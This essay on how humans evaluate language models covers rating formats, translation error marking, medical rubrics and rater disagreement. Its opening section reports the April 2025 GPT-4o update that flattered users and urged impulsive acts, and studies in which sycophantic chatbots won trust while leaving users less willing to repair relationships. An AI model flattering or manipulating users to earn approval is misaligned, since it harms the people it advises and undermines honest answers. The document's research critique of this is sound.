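### Preference as a stand-in for benefit

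HUMAINE's question about the overall winner was the vaguest of its five, and the one people answered most decisively. Developers like such questions because they are quick to answer and usually produce a winner. Researchers disagree about whether the response people prefer is also the one that helps them most.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. It believes that a new signal based on users' clicks and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

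None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Its user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which all tend to favour a model that pleases people. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and started restoring the old version the next day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

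This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The case is therefore stronger evidence that user preferences failed to reveal the problem than that they caused it. User feedback still had some value. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when the problem became clear two days after the release.

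Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence that people can prefer responses that benefit them less. The final version of Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophancy, published in *Science* in March 2026, includes a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right than those who talked to a more balanced one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they also trusted the chatbot more, in addition to giving it the higher quality ratings described earlier.

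In the other experiments, which used imagined conflicts, neither the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) nor whether people believed a human had written it made a significant difference to their judgements. The harm came from the agreement itself, so a criterion that marked answers down for gushing language would have missed it.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average. However, training may not fully reproduce this tendency. The researchers had a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts. Its picks were about as likely to be disempowering as answers chosen without it.

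Defenders of preference can reply that users know their own aims. Only the person asking knows whether they want a quick fact, a full explanation or a little sympathy, and an expert who decides that sympathy shouldn't count is imposing their own values. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this, although their findings are awkward for anyone relying on preferences. They think people have to discover their own values, and warn that an AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's may disempower the user, even if the aim is to help. They also allow that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer, as adults sometimes do.

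The experiments on sycophancy are open to the same objection. In the imagined conflicts, the person counted as "in the wrong" because Reddit users had voted that way, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint that the human advice they used for comparison probably reflects American norms. The real conflicts were ambiguous by design, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. People also reject some chatbot advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

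This defence covers what users want, but not whether an answer is factually correct. The person who missed a tablet is the best judge of whether they want reassurance, but not of whether answer B's advice is safe. A study can ask users what they wanted and have a pharmacist check the advice, without imposing one person's values on another.

Advice about personal conflicts is harder to judge because there is no guidance to check it against. The best evidence may be what users think after they have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues found some conversations in which people had sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Such conversations had far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average, partly because the researchers often identified them by the users' regret. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false had more thumbs-up ratings than average. Later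 ratings can therefore capture regret about a message, but not mistakes that users never discover.

### Ways of choosing criteria

If neither users' preferences nor experts' opinions can settle what to measure, it matters how researchers choose their criteria. HUMAINE's factor analysis used ratings from hundreds of ordinary people, and it exposed distinctions that mattered to researchers but not to participants. But factor analysis can only group the scales that researchers put in. The pilot's 30 scales included the model's accuracy, tone and cultural awareness, but none measured whether users had understood the answer, made their own decision or felt better a week later. No analysis of those ratings could have produced a dimension for autonomy or wellbeing. Factor analysis also finds which ratings go together, not which ones matter, so a quality vital to users could still disappear into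 a larger cluster.

Interviews can reveal criteria that nobody thought to include. van der Maden and Zhu (2024), in *Blind Spot in Human-centered AI Evaluation*, complain that even studies with realistic tasks often fall back on superficial questions, such as whether people liked the interaction. They suggest borrowing from how psychologists develop questionnaires. To measure stress at work, for example, psychologists might interview employees about their stress, turn the answers into specific questions, such as how often people feel overwhelmed by their workload, and then test those questions. For language models, researchers could watch people use a chatbot at work, or prompt them at random times of day to report how it is going.

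The proposal is sensible, but van der Maden and Zhu don't test it. Interviews also have a blind spot, because people can't describe harms they haven't noticed. Someone who took two tablets on a chatbot's advice and felt fine would probably remember the conversation as helpful.

Experts can fill some of that gap. A pharmacist would put double doses on the list immediately, and Ziems and colleagues suggest that psychologists, doctors and teachers could contribute measures that their fields already use. But experts also have blind spots. Even the OpenAI testers who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Experts are also more likely than the public to treat their own priorities as the natural ones, a danger that defenders of preference warn about.

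Public participation gives a say to people the other methods tend to leave out, including those who never use the model. Van der Maden and Zhu suggest workshops in which users help write the questions, and standing panels that revise them as models and habits change. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formula for deciding which affected people should take part, but suggest starting with those who have the least say in the design and those the system is most likely to harm. Public participation takes time, and the people who turn up may not be typical of those who don't.

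These methods serve different purposes, so the order in which researchers use them may matter more than which one they prefer. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, researchers could first interview patients and carers, then ask pharmacists which dangers the interviews missed. A public panel could decide how much weight to give kindness or speed once the advice is safe. Factor analysis would be most useful at the end, to find groups of questions to which each rater gives almost the same answer, so that researchers can drop some of them.

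## Ways of asking: scores, comparisons, rubrics and marked errors

After choosing a criterion, researchers have to decide how to ask about it. A pharmacist checking the accuracy of the two answers about the missed tablet could say yes or no to each, score each out of 5 or 100, pick the more accurate one, check each against a list of conditions, or highlight the mistakes. These formats take different amounts of work, and the choice of format can change which answer is rated higher.

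### Seven formats

| Format | What the rater sees and does | What researchers record | Effort | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Reads one answer and says whether it meets a condition | A yes or a no | Low | A slightly vague answer and a useless one can both get a "no" |
| 1-to-5 scale | Reads one answer and picks a level | A whole number | Low | Raters differ in what they mean by a 4 |
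| 0-to-100 slider | Reads one answer and sets a marker | A number | Low | Raters use different parts of the scale |
| Pairwise comparison | Reads two answers and picks the better one | The winner, or sometimes a tie | Grows quickly with the number of answers | Gives no sign of how much better the winner is, or whether it is any good |
| Best-worst scaling | Reads several answers, often four, and picks the best and the worst | Two picks | A lot of reading per screen | Forces choices between answers that are nearly equal |
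| Rubric | Checks one answer against a list of conditions | The conditions met, and usually a points total | Moderate for the rater, high for whoever writes the list | Misses anything not on the list |
| Error marking | Highlights each mistake in a text and says how serious it is | The place and severity of each error, sometimes its type | High | Gives no credit for what the text does well |

Yes-or-no questions work best when the line between yes and no is sharp. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that they can then improve agreement between raters. For example, "Does the answer tell the person to skip the missed tablet?" is a better question than "Is the answer clear?", which leaves each rater to decide how clear is clear enough.

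Comparisons spare raters from deciding what a score of 4 means, but they require many more judgments. Rating eight answers directly takes eight ratings, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, and in general *n* answers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Best-worst scaling covers the pairs faster. When a rater picks the best and worst of four answers, those two picks settle five of the six pairs, and only the order of the middle two remains unknown. Researchers usually give an answer +1 each time a rater picks it as best and −1 each time as worst.

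Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring depends on the criterion. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) tested scoring and ranking on computer-written summaries and found ranking more reliable for coherence but not for repetition. Most of the summaries had little repetition, and raters weren't allowed ties, so they may have had to order some summaries more or less arbitrarily.

### When scores and preferences disagree

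Suppose three people score the tablet answers from 1 to 5. A pharmacist gives the dry, correct answer A a 5 and the kind, wrong answer B a 1. Two laypeople each give A a 3 and B a 4. From the same scores, A has the higher mean (3.67 against 3), but two of the three raters prefer B.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use economic theory to argue that such means can misrepresent what raters prefer. They object, among other things, that a 1-to-5 scale gives only an order. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step between them may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. For example, these raters might follow the advice only if they scored it 4 or higher, so that the step from 3 to 4 matters four times as much as any other. Replacing the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 would reflect this, and B would then win by 5 to 4.67, even though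 the raters' opinions had not changed. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers that used these scales treated the steps as equal, and only one justified doing so.

People also use the same scale differently. A pharmacist who avoids extreme scores might express the same opinion as a 4 and a 2, and the two answers' averages would then tie at 3.33. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averaging across raters is safe only if everyone agrees on the best and worst possible outputs and gives them the same scores. Researchers can get closer to this in translation by showing raters a good and a bad translation of the same sentence, but they can't do it for a bedtime story because it could be excellent in too many ways.

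Rounding can mislead even with one rater and equal steps between scores. Suppose a rater values two answers from model X at 2.1 each, and two from model Y at 2.0 and 2.9, but has to round up to a whole number. X gets 3 and 3, while Y gets 2 and 3. X then averages 3 and Y 2.5, though the rater thinks Y's answers are better on average (2.45 against 2.1). This can happen only when the models are less than a point apart, but new models are often only slightly better than old ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend sliders over 1-to-5 scales.

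The usual reply is that comparisons discard the size of a difference. The pharmacist scored A four points above B because B's advice was wrong, and the laypeople scored B one point above A, perhaps because B was nicer. A vote counts these opinions equally. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept this criticism and point out that a model could win more than half of its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes failed catastrophically.

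In a third method for open-ended writing, system-level probabilistic assessment, each rater reads a fixed number of outputs from both models and then estimates how likely they are to prefer one model to the other. The researchers who proposed it tested it on stories by different sizes of GPT-3. It recovered all five of the preferences they expected, while averaging 1-to-5 scores recovered two. But they based those expectations partly on an assumption that people prefer stories from larger models. Each rater also decides privately how much one terrible output should count, so a researcher can't check how much weight it got.

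For the missed tablet, neither the mean nor the vote is a good way to find the safer answer. A had the higher mean only because there were few laypeople. With five laypeople instead of two, B would have won on the mean too, by 3.5 to 3.33. If the study is about accuracy, the laypeople's scores shouldn't be included.

### The Fraunhofer comparison

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, tested several formats on the same texts. They had four models answer the question "Why are listening tests conducted?" about an intranet page from their German research institute, Fraunhofer IIS, and kept one of the best and one of the worst answers from each. Twenty people judged the eight texts, five in each of four formats: a 1-to-5 scale, yes-or-no questions, pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling. The researchers used two further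 methods, written comments and interviews, alongside all four formats.

GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last in every format. Luminous Base ranked ahead of Llama 2 in pairwise comparison but behind it overall in the other three. Popp and colleagues conclude that the choice of method can influence results. That is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it because, as they acknowledge, five people per format are too few to compare the models. Some of the figures are also puzzling. The researchers report no correlation between the model rankings from pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling, yet by their description only the order of the middle two models differed, which would give a fairly high correlation.

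The study is more useful on how much effort each format takes. The table gives the time each one took, along with the researchers' estimates of how many raters a proper comparison of the four models would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour. The number of judgements follows from the study's design.

| Format | Judgements per rater | Average time | Raters needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
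| 1-to-5 scale | 80 | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 80 | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best-worst scaling | 56 | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Pairwise comparison | 280 | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

Pairwise comparison took the longest overall because raters had to compare all 28 pairs on ten criteria, although each judgement took only about 13 seconds, compared with 20 on the 1-to-5 scale. The total time for best-worst scaling understates how long the method takes, because its raters judged only two criteria, honesty and comprehensibility.

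The scale looks cheaper mostly because it is estimated to need about a tenth as many raters. This estimate depends on how strongly each format separated the models, which is hard to measure with five people. I trust the times in the table more than the costs.

Popp and colleagues also say that all four formats gave valid results, because scores tended to be higher for texts closer in meaning to a reference answer. They had chosen the bad texts for being unlike that answer, so any format that let raters recognise a bad text would probably have passed this test.

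In interviews, participants described problems that couldn't be seen in the scores. Three of the five people doing pairwise comparisons found them tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Two of the five answering yes-or-no questions wanted an option such as "partly true". Across all the formats, 45% of participants had trouble judging whether a text was honest, partly because they couldn't know what the model intended. Many also found criteria such as readability and fluency hard to tell apart, even with the researchers' definitions.

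Some raters had never seen those definitions. *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, a companion study by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, reports that a definition appeared only when a rater held the pointer over a small icon. Clicking the icon sent the rater back to the top of the page. All five people using the 1-to-5 scale were also frustrated at having to scroll between the text and the questions.

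The team redesigned the scale's interface and tried it on five new raters. They added an introductory page, put the definitions in fold-out boxes, kept the texts visible while raters scrolled, and asked more specifically for written reasons. The response rate for written comments rose by 130%, and the average amount written rose from 52 to 177 words. Raters chose the middle score 33 times out of 400 ratings, down from 59. They took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they wrote more.

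Mertsiotaki and colleagues also report more consistent ratings, but the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, rose only from 0.965 to 0.975. The confidence intervals printed beside these figures don't contain them, so the reporting contains an error. The redesign also replaced the labels on the scale, which could by itself have moved people away from the middle. The increase in written comments is more convincing, though with five people in each group it could partly reflect who took part.

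### Marking errors in translations

Scores and comparisons don't show a developer what was wrong with a text. Machine translation researchers have done the most to solve this by having raters mark the errors. Translation suits the method because raters can check every phrase against the original.

The most detailed scheme in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A trained rater highlights each error, chooses a category such as "accuracy/mistranslation" or "fluency/grammar", and calls the error major or minor. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the version described by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, each major error costs five points and each minor error one:

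score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

One of their examples is the English sentence "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted". A program translated it into German using the word for cabbages instead of collards and the word for lard instead of chard. The translation would score −10 if a rater called both errors major, and −6 if the rater called the cabbages error minor and the lard error major.

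Under this formula, doubling a text's length at the same quality doubles the penalty, because a longer text has more room for errors. One mistake can also count twice. In another example, a program translated "entered" as if it meant typing something in, which affected two separate words of the German sentence, and the rater marked both. MQM is also expensive, because it needs specially trained raters, whom Kocmi and colleagues paid double the hourly rate of translators.

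Error span annotation, or ESA, is their simpler alternative. Raters mark major and minor errors without categorising them, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The score can reflect the errors they have just marked, but they don't have to follow a formula. The rater of the sentence about collards gave it 17.

Kocmi and colleagues compared the two schemes on English-to-German translations by 12 programs and one human. The typical rater took 34 seconds per passage with ESA and 49 with MQM. With each scheme, 94.9% of pairs of systems came out in the same order as in an earlier, high-quality MQM study. When the researchers ignored the ESA raters' overall scores and applied the MQM formula to the errors they had marked, the ranking got worse, so the overall scores added information beyond the marked errors.

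The evidence on agreement is less clear. Scores from two groups of ESA raters correlated at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups of MQM raters, but the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. Kocmi and colleagues also had raters repeat their work two months later. They write that ESA did better on every measure of agreement, but in their table MQM raters were more consistent with themselves on one measure, a rank correlation (0.21 against 0.15 for ESA).

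Raters did not reliably find the same errors under either scheme. When MQM raters repeated the task, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with their earlier ones. The number of errors also depended heavily on the rater, even though marked errors look more objective than a score out of 5. Raters in the earlier MQM study marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the new MQM raters marked 0.53 in the same translations.

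To check whether raters were paying attention, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, turning "the meeting again yesterday" into "the meeting squirrels tense". ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but highlighted the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters. A developer who wants to find and fix particular errors may therefore still prefer MQM.

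### How WMT rates translations now

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, started with scores for adequacy and fluency in 2006, switched to rankings in 2008 and returned to scores, now from 0 to 100, in 2017. It adopted ESA in 2024. In 2025 it used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated and MQM for the other two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

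In 2025, average rating times ranged from 23 seconds per passage for English to Ukrainian to 101 seconds for English to Italian. The correlation between raters' scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and neither speed nor the number of errors marked predicted it. One likely reason for this range is that the correlation can depend on the spread in translation quality as much as on the raters. Many programs wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian and scored close to zero, so raters could easily agree on which translations were bad. In Maasai nearly all the translations were bad, and even the human translation averaged less than 10 out of 100.

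Error marking also tends not to capture good writing. Literary texts received the highest scores that year, which surprised the organisers. They suggest that a translation with no technical errors may score well even if it loses the author's voice. A researcher who re-marked 40 documents translated into Serbian tried to correct for this by highlighting exceptionally natural passages as well as errors, which the official format did not allow. GemTrans, a program in the middle of the official ranking, had the largest share of its words in such passages, at 5.7%, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation. These figures reflect one person's judgement.

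The problem grows as translation programs improve. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that they now surpass human reference translations on accuracy, and that different rating protocols rank them inconsistently. Accuracy errors largely determine MQM scores, and ESA raters are instructed to focus on whether the translation preserves the meaning. Once most programs get the meaning right, formats that focus on accuracy are less able to distinguish between them.

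For 2026, WMT (2026) chose contrastive ESA, a format that combines scoring with comparison. Raters see several translations of the same document side by side, mark the errors in each and score each one separately. This lets them compare the translations directly, and the scores show how large the differences are. The organisers also planned to have people rate almost every system entered. In 2025 they had used automatic measures to decide which systems people would see.

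The main evidence for the new format comes from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which professional translators rated English-to-Japanese translations one, two, three or four at a time. Rating three at a time cut the average time per passage from 77.8 seconds to 53.7 (31%). The typical gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. Rating four at a time was slower than rating three, and most of the raters said their limit was three or fewer.

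Part of the saving may come from less thorough marking, though. Raters marked 1.9 errors per passage when they saw one translation and 1.5 when they saw three, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Zouhar and colleagues also found that seeing a strong translation lowered the scores of the others on the screen, but only very slightly. Some rankings changed, with the human translation coming fifth of ten when raters saw translations singly and third when they saw three or four together.

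The new format also replaces the continuous slider with steps of five points and describes what each range means. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means a translation needs only light proofreading. In a smaller test where raters saw one translation at a time, the new scale and clearer instructions together reduced the gap between raters from 15.9 points to 13.4, though the work took slightly longer. The stepped scale departs only slightly from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's advice to use continuous scales, because rounding to one of 21 possible scores distorts ratings far less than rounding to one of five. The descriptions also make raters more likely to mean the same thing by a number.

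### Rubrics written by experts

Error marking is harder to apply to a chatbot's advice because there is no original text to check it against, and the worst fault may be an omission. A rubric can deal with omissions by listing in advance what a good answer should contain. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes the usual parts of a rubric as a set of criteria, a description of what counts as meeting each one, and a scheme for adding up the scores.

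HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example of a benchmark that uses rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some generated by models and others written by people trying to make models fail. Physicians wrote 48,562 conditions for judging the answers, or about ten per conversation. Each conversation has its own list, so an answer about chest pain doesn't have to meet the same conditions as one about a routine check-up.

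Every conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. Each condition is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explains. The score is the number of points earned as a share of the maximum available. A rubric in this style for the missed tablet might look like this:

| Condition (invented for illustration) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
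|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to skip the missed tablet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Warns against taking two tablets to catch up | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Says that some medicines have different rules | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reassures the person | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises taking the missed tablet now | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Total (maximum 25)** | | **23** | **−8** |

A scores 23/25, or 0.92, and B scores below zero. B gets credit for its kindness but loses more for the wrong advice. A layperson could apply most of this rubric correctly without knowing the rule about missed doses, because the expert has already written it into the conditions. In HealthBench, a language model, GPT-4.1, checks the answers against the rubrics. The rubrics already contain the physicians' judgement, so no person needs to read a new model's answers.

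Assigning points also takes judgement, and another pharmacist might not have made warning against a double dose worth four times as much as reassurance. Adding up the points also lets strengths offset weaknesses. An answer that met the first four conditions but ended by suggesting the tablet now "if you're worried" would get 15 out of 25, or 0.6, which looks mediocre rather than dangerous. Averaging over thousands of conversations hides such answers even more. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower and they still handled emergencies unreliably. An average can hide the same problem in newer models.

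Rubrics also miss problems their writers didn't expect. Under the rubric above, an answer that gave all the right advice would lose nothing for inventing an interaction with orange juice or for being 900 words long. Writers can add a general condition about false statements or length, but whoever applies it then has to know what is false or decide what is too long, which is the kind of judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

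HealthBench's conversations also end with the model's reply. The rubric can check whether that reply includes a question about which medicine the person takes, but not how the person would have answered or whether they would have taken the tablet.

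## Choosing raters and interpreting their disagreement

Raters who don't have an expert's rubric to follow must rely on their own knowledge, so it matters who they are.

### Matching raters to criteria

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* bases the choice of rater on whether the judgement requires specialist knowledge, personal experience or familiarity with the situation. Spotting a dangerous error in medical advice requires clinical training, and checking a legal argument requires a lawyer. The person who asked a question is usually the best judge of whether the answer was useful to them. Trained raters are a good choice for marking well-defined errors, such as mistranslated words, because people can learn to do this with a guide and some practice.

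Expertise in one criterion doesn't carry over to the others, so a study of both accuracy and reassurance may need two groups of raters.

Different groups of raters can give very different results. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news article summaries written by sixteen programs. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The two groups' average scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072.

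Each crowd worker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't answering at random. But only about 1% of the variation in their scores depended on which program had written the summary, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the figure was between 18% and 34%. The crowd's scores depended more on which news article was being summarized, so the workers may have been partly rating the story. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the experts had also followed a different procedure, in which they rated in two rounds and saw one another's first-round scores in the second. Whatever the cause, a developer would have learned almost nothing from the crowd about which program wrote the best summaries, despite the workers' agreement.

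### Answers beyond the rater's competence

People can still rate an answer they aren't able to judge. In Shekar and colleagues' study, for example, laypeople accepted inaccurate medical answers. Researchers can give such raters more time, reference material or tools, or split the judgement into parts that are easier to check.

Extra time helps raters who could find the mistake but haven't found it yet. A careful reader might notice that answer B leads to taking two tablets two hours apart, but more time won't help them judge whether that is dangerous.

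Reference material can help laypeople spot errors, since someone with the NHS rule on missed doses beside the answer can see that B breaks it. But they need the guidance for the right medicine, because a layperson who applied the general rule to insulin would be confidently wrong.

Tools that look up facts or do arithmetic help in a similar way. Tools that offer a verdict are riskier because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before giving their own usually followed it, even when it was wrong. Researchers who want an independent opinion should therefore collect it before showing raters the tool's verdict.

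But the same article warns that people working without help are poor at turning a long answer and a complex rubric into a single number. They also tend to revise their criteria as they go, so they may judge the fiftieth answer by a different standard from the first. The article proposes splitting the judgement, with experts listing the pieces of information a good answer needs and a language model then searching each answer for them. It gives no results for this method, which its author's group is developing. For factual criteria, the method should work for the same reason that an expert's rubric does.

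Splitting works less well for criteria that people understand but can't define precisely. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a story about researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting raters to agree and achieved close agreement, but few viewers would have accepted the result, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights.

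When a rater lacks knowledge, reference material and splitting are the most promising remedies, because both let an expert supply the knowledge beforehand. None of the four remedies will be enough if nobody involved in the study knows what a correct answer looks like.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually begin by measuring how much their raters disagree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters gave the same label, but this can look impressive when nearly every item deserves the same label. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers, and each calls 80 of them good:

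| | Rater 2 says good | Rater 2 says bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 says good** | 70 | 10 |
| **Rater 1 says bad** | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 answers out of 100. If both had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would both have said "good" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both "bad" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would have agreed on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

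kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

If each rater had called only half the answers good, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. A low kappa can therefore come partly from a lopsided set of answers, so comparing kappas from studies with different proportions of good and bad answers is risky.

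The low kappa still reflects real disagreement. Of the 20 answers the first rater called bad, the second called only 10 bad. A developer looking for bad answers would want to know that, and the 80% agreement figure doesn't show it. The clearest report would include the table of counts as well as kappa.

Kappa doesn't show why two raters disagree, or which of them, if either, is wrong. The basic version also treats every disagreement as equally serious, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions fix this.

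To measure agreement, Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone rates every item, and Krippendorff's alpha for groups in which different people rate different items.

### Why raters disagree

Suppose several raters disagree about whether answer B is safe. One clicked "yes" without reading the answer. Another took "safe" to mean free of offensive language. A third understood the question but couldn't tell whether taking two tablets close together would do any harm. Two others know that this medicine is harmless at double the dose but disagree about whether a chatbot should give such advice at all.

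These are examples of carelessness, unclear instructions, a hard item and a real difference of view. All four would lower kappa, but they leave different traces and call for different responses:

| Source | Typical pattern | How to test for it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A few raters disagree with everyone, on easy items too | Check their speed, and repeat some items | Remove their ratings |
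| Unclear instructions | Many raters disagree, and their reasons refer to different things | Rewrite the question and try it again | Use the clearer version |
| Hard items | Disagreement clusters on a few items, and raters change their own answers | Add reference material or ask experts | Get a better-informed judgement |
| Differences of view | Raters split the same way on similar items and stand by their answers | Ask for reasons, and compare groups | Report the split |

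Researchers can build most of these tests into a study. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot, then examining each disagreement to see whether a clearer task would remove it. They also suggest deciding in advance how subjective the task is. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Labelling a blurry photograph involves some ambiguity. Whether people judge a remark to be sexist depends on their beliefs and experience, so researchers should expect them to differ.

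A single task can contain both easy and contested items. Kraus and Kroll give an example in which raters look for opinions about religion. They expect raters to agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is a factual statement, but to disagree about a remark that describes the misery in some men's eyes and ends with "Bless them!"

Careless raters are the easiest to catch, but screening for them can also remove people with unpopular opinions. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) flagged raters of chatbot conversations who disagreed with others unusually often, gave the same response again and again, or took a strangely short or long time. They then inspected each flagged rater's responses by hand and removed 31 people. The manual check matters because a rater who often disagrees may be careless, or may be one of the few in the study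 with a particular point of view. Speed and repeated items are fairer tests because neither penalises an opinion.

Repeating an item does not always distinguish a rater with a firm opinion from one who has misread the instructions, because the second rater will probably misread them the same way both times. Asking for a short written reason is the best way to tell the two apart.

### The case for keeping differences of view

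When raters disagree because they hold different views, a majority vote discards some of that difference. Perspectivism is the position that researchers should keep such differences in their data and results. Some of the best-known evidence for it comes from DICES, a dataset of safety ratings (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The researchers had people try to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and had others rate the conversations. Most such studies use three to five raters per conversation. In the part of DICES described here, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations, and 104 remained after the researchers removed those who did poor work. The raters were recruited from different age and ethnic groups, and answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes"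 to any question, the researchers counted that rater as judging the conversation unsafe.

In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when they got back. Sixty-one raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

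With a normal-sized panel, the label would have depended heavily on which raters were chosen. A majority of three raters drawn at random would call the conversation unsafe about 30% of the time if the pool split like the White raters, and about 78% of the time if it split like the Black raters. Readers couldn't tell this from a published label of "safe" or "unsafe".

Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across all of DICES, which also includes 990 conversations rated by people in the US and India, they found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. They estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters of either gender. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters.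 A statistical model that included the combinations also predicted ratings only slightly better than one that didn't. Demographic groups are therefore a rough guide to differences of view, and a study with a perfectly balanced panel could still miss a disagreement unrelated to age, race or gender.

The evidence shows that a small panel can make a contested judgement look settled. HUMAINE's age differences raise the same concern about model rankings. But Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement in DICES from rater error and poor task design, so we can't tell from the dataset how much of the disagreement is worth keeping.

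Researchers who want to preserve information about disagreement can publish every rating, or at least the distribution. An answer that every rater scores 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests comparing whole distributions with measures such as Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the distance is two points per rating.

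### The case for settling disagreements

Perspectivism makes little sense when a question has a right answer. If nine laypeople think a double dose of a medicine is fine and a pharmacist knows it isn't, preserving all ten opinions won't make the advice safer. For errors such as dangerous drug combinations and false legal citations, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends treating substantial disagreement as a warning and consulting experts or outside sources.

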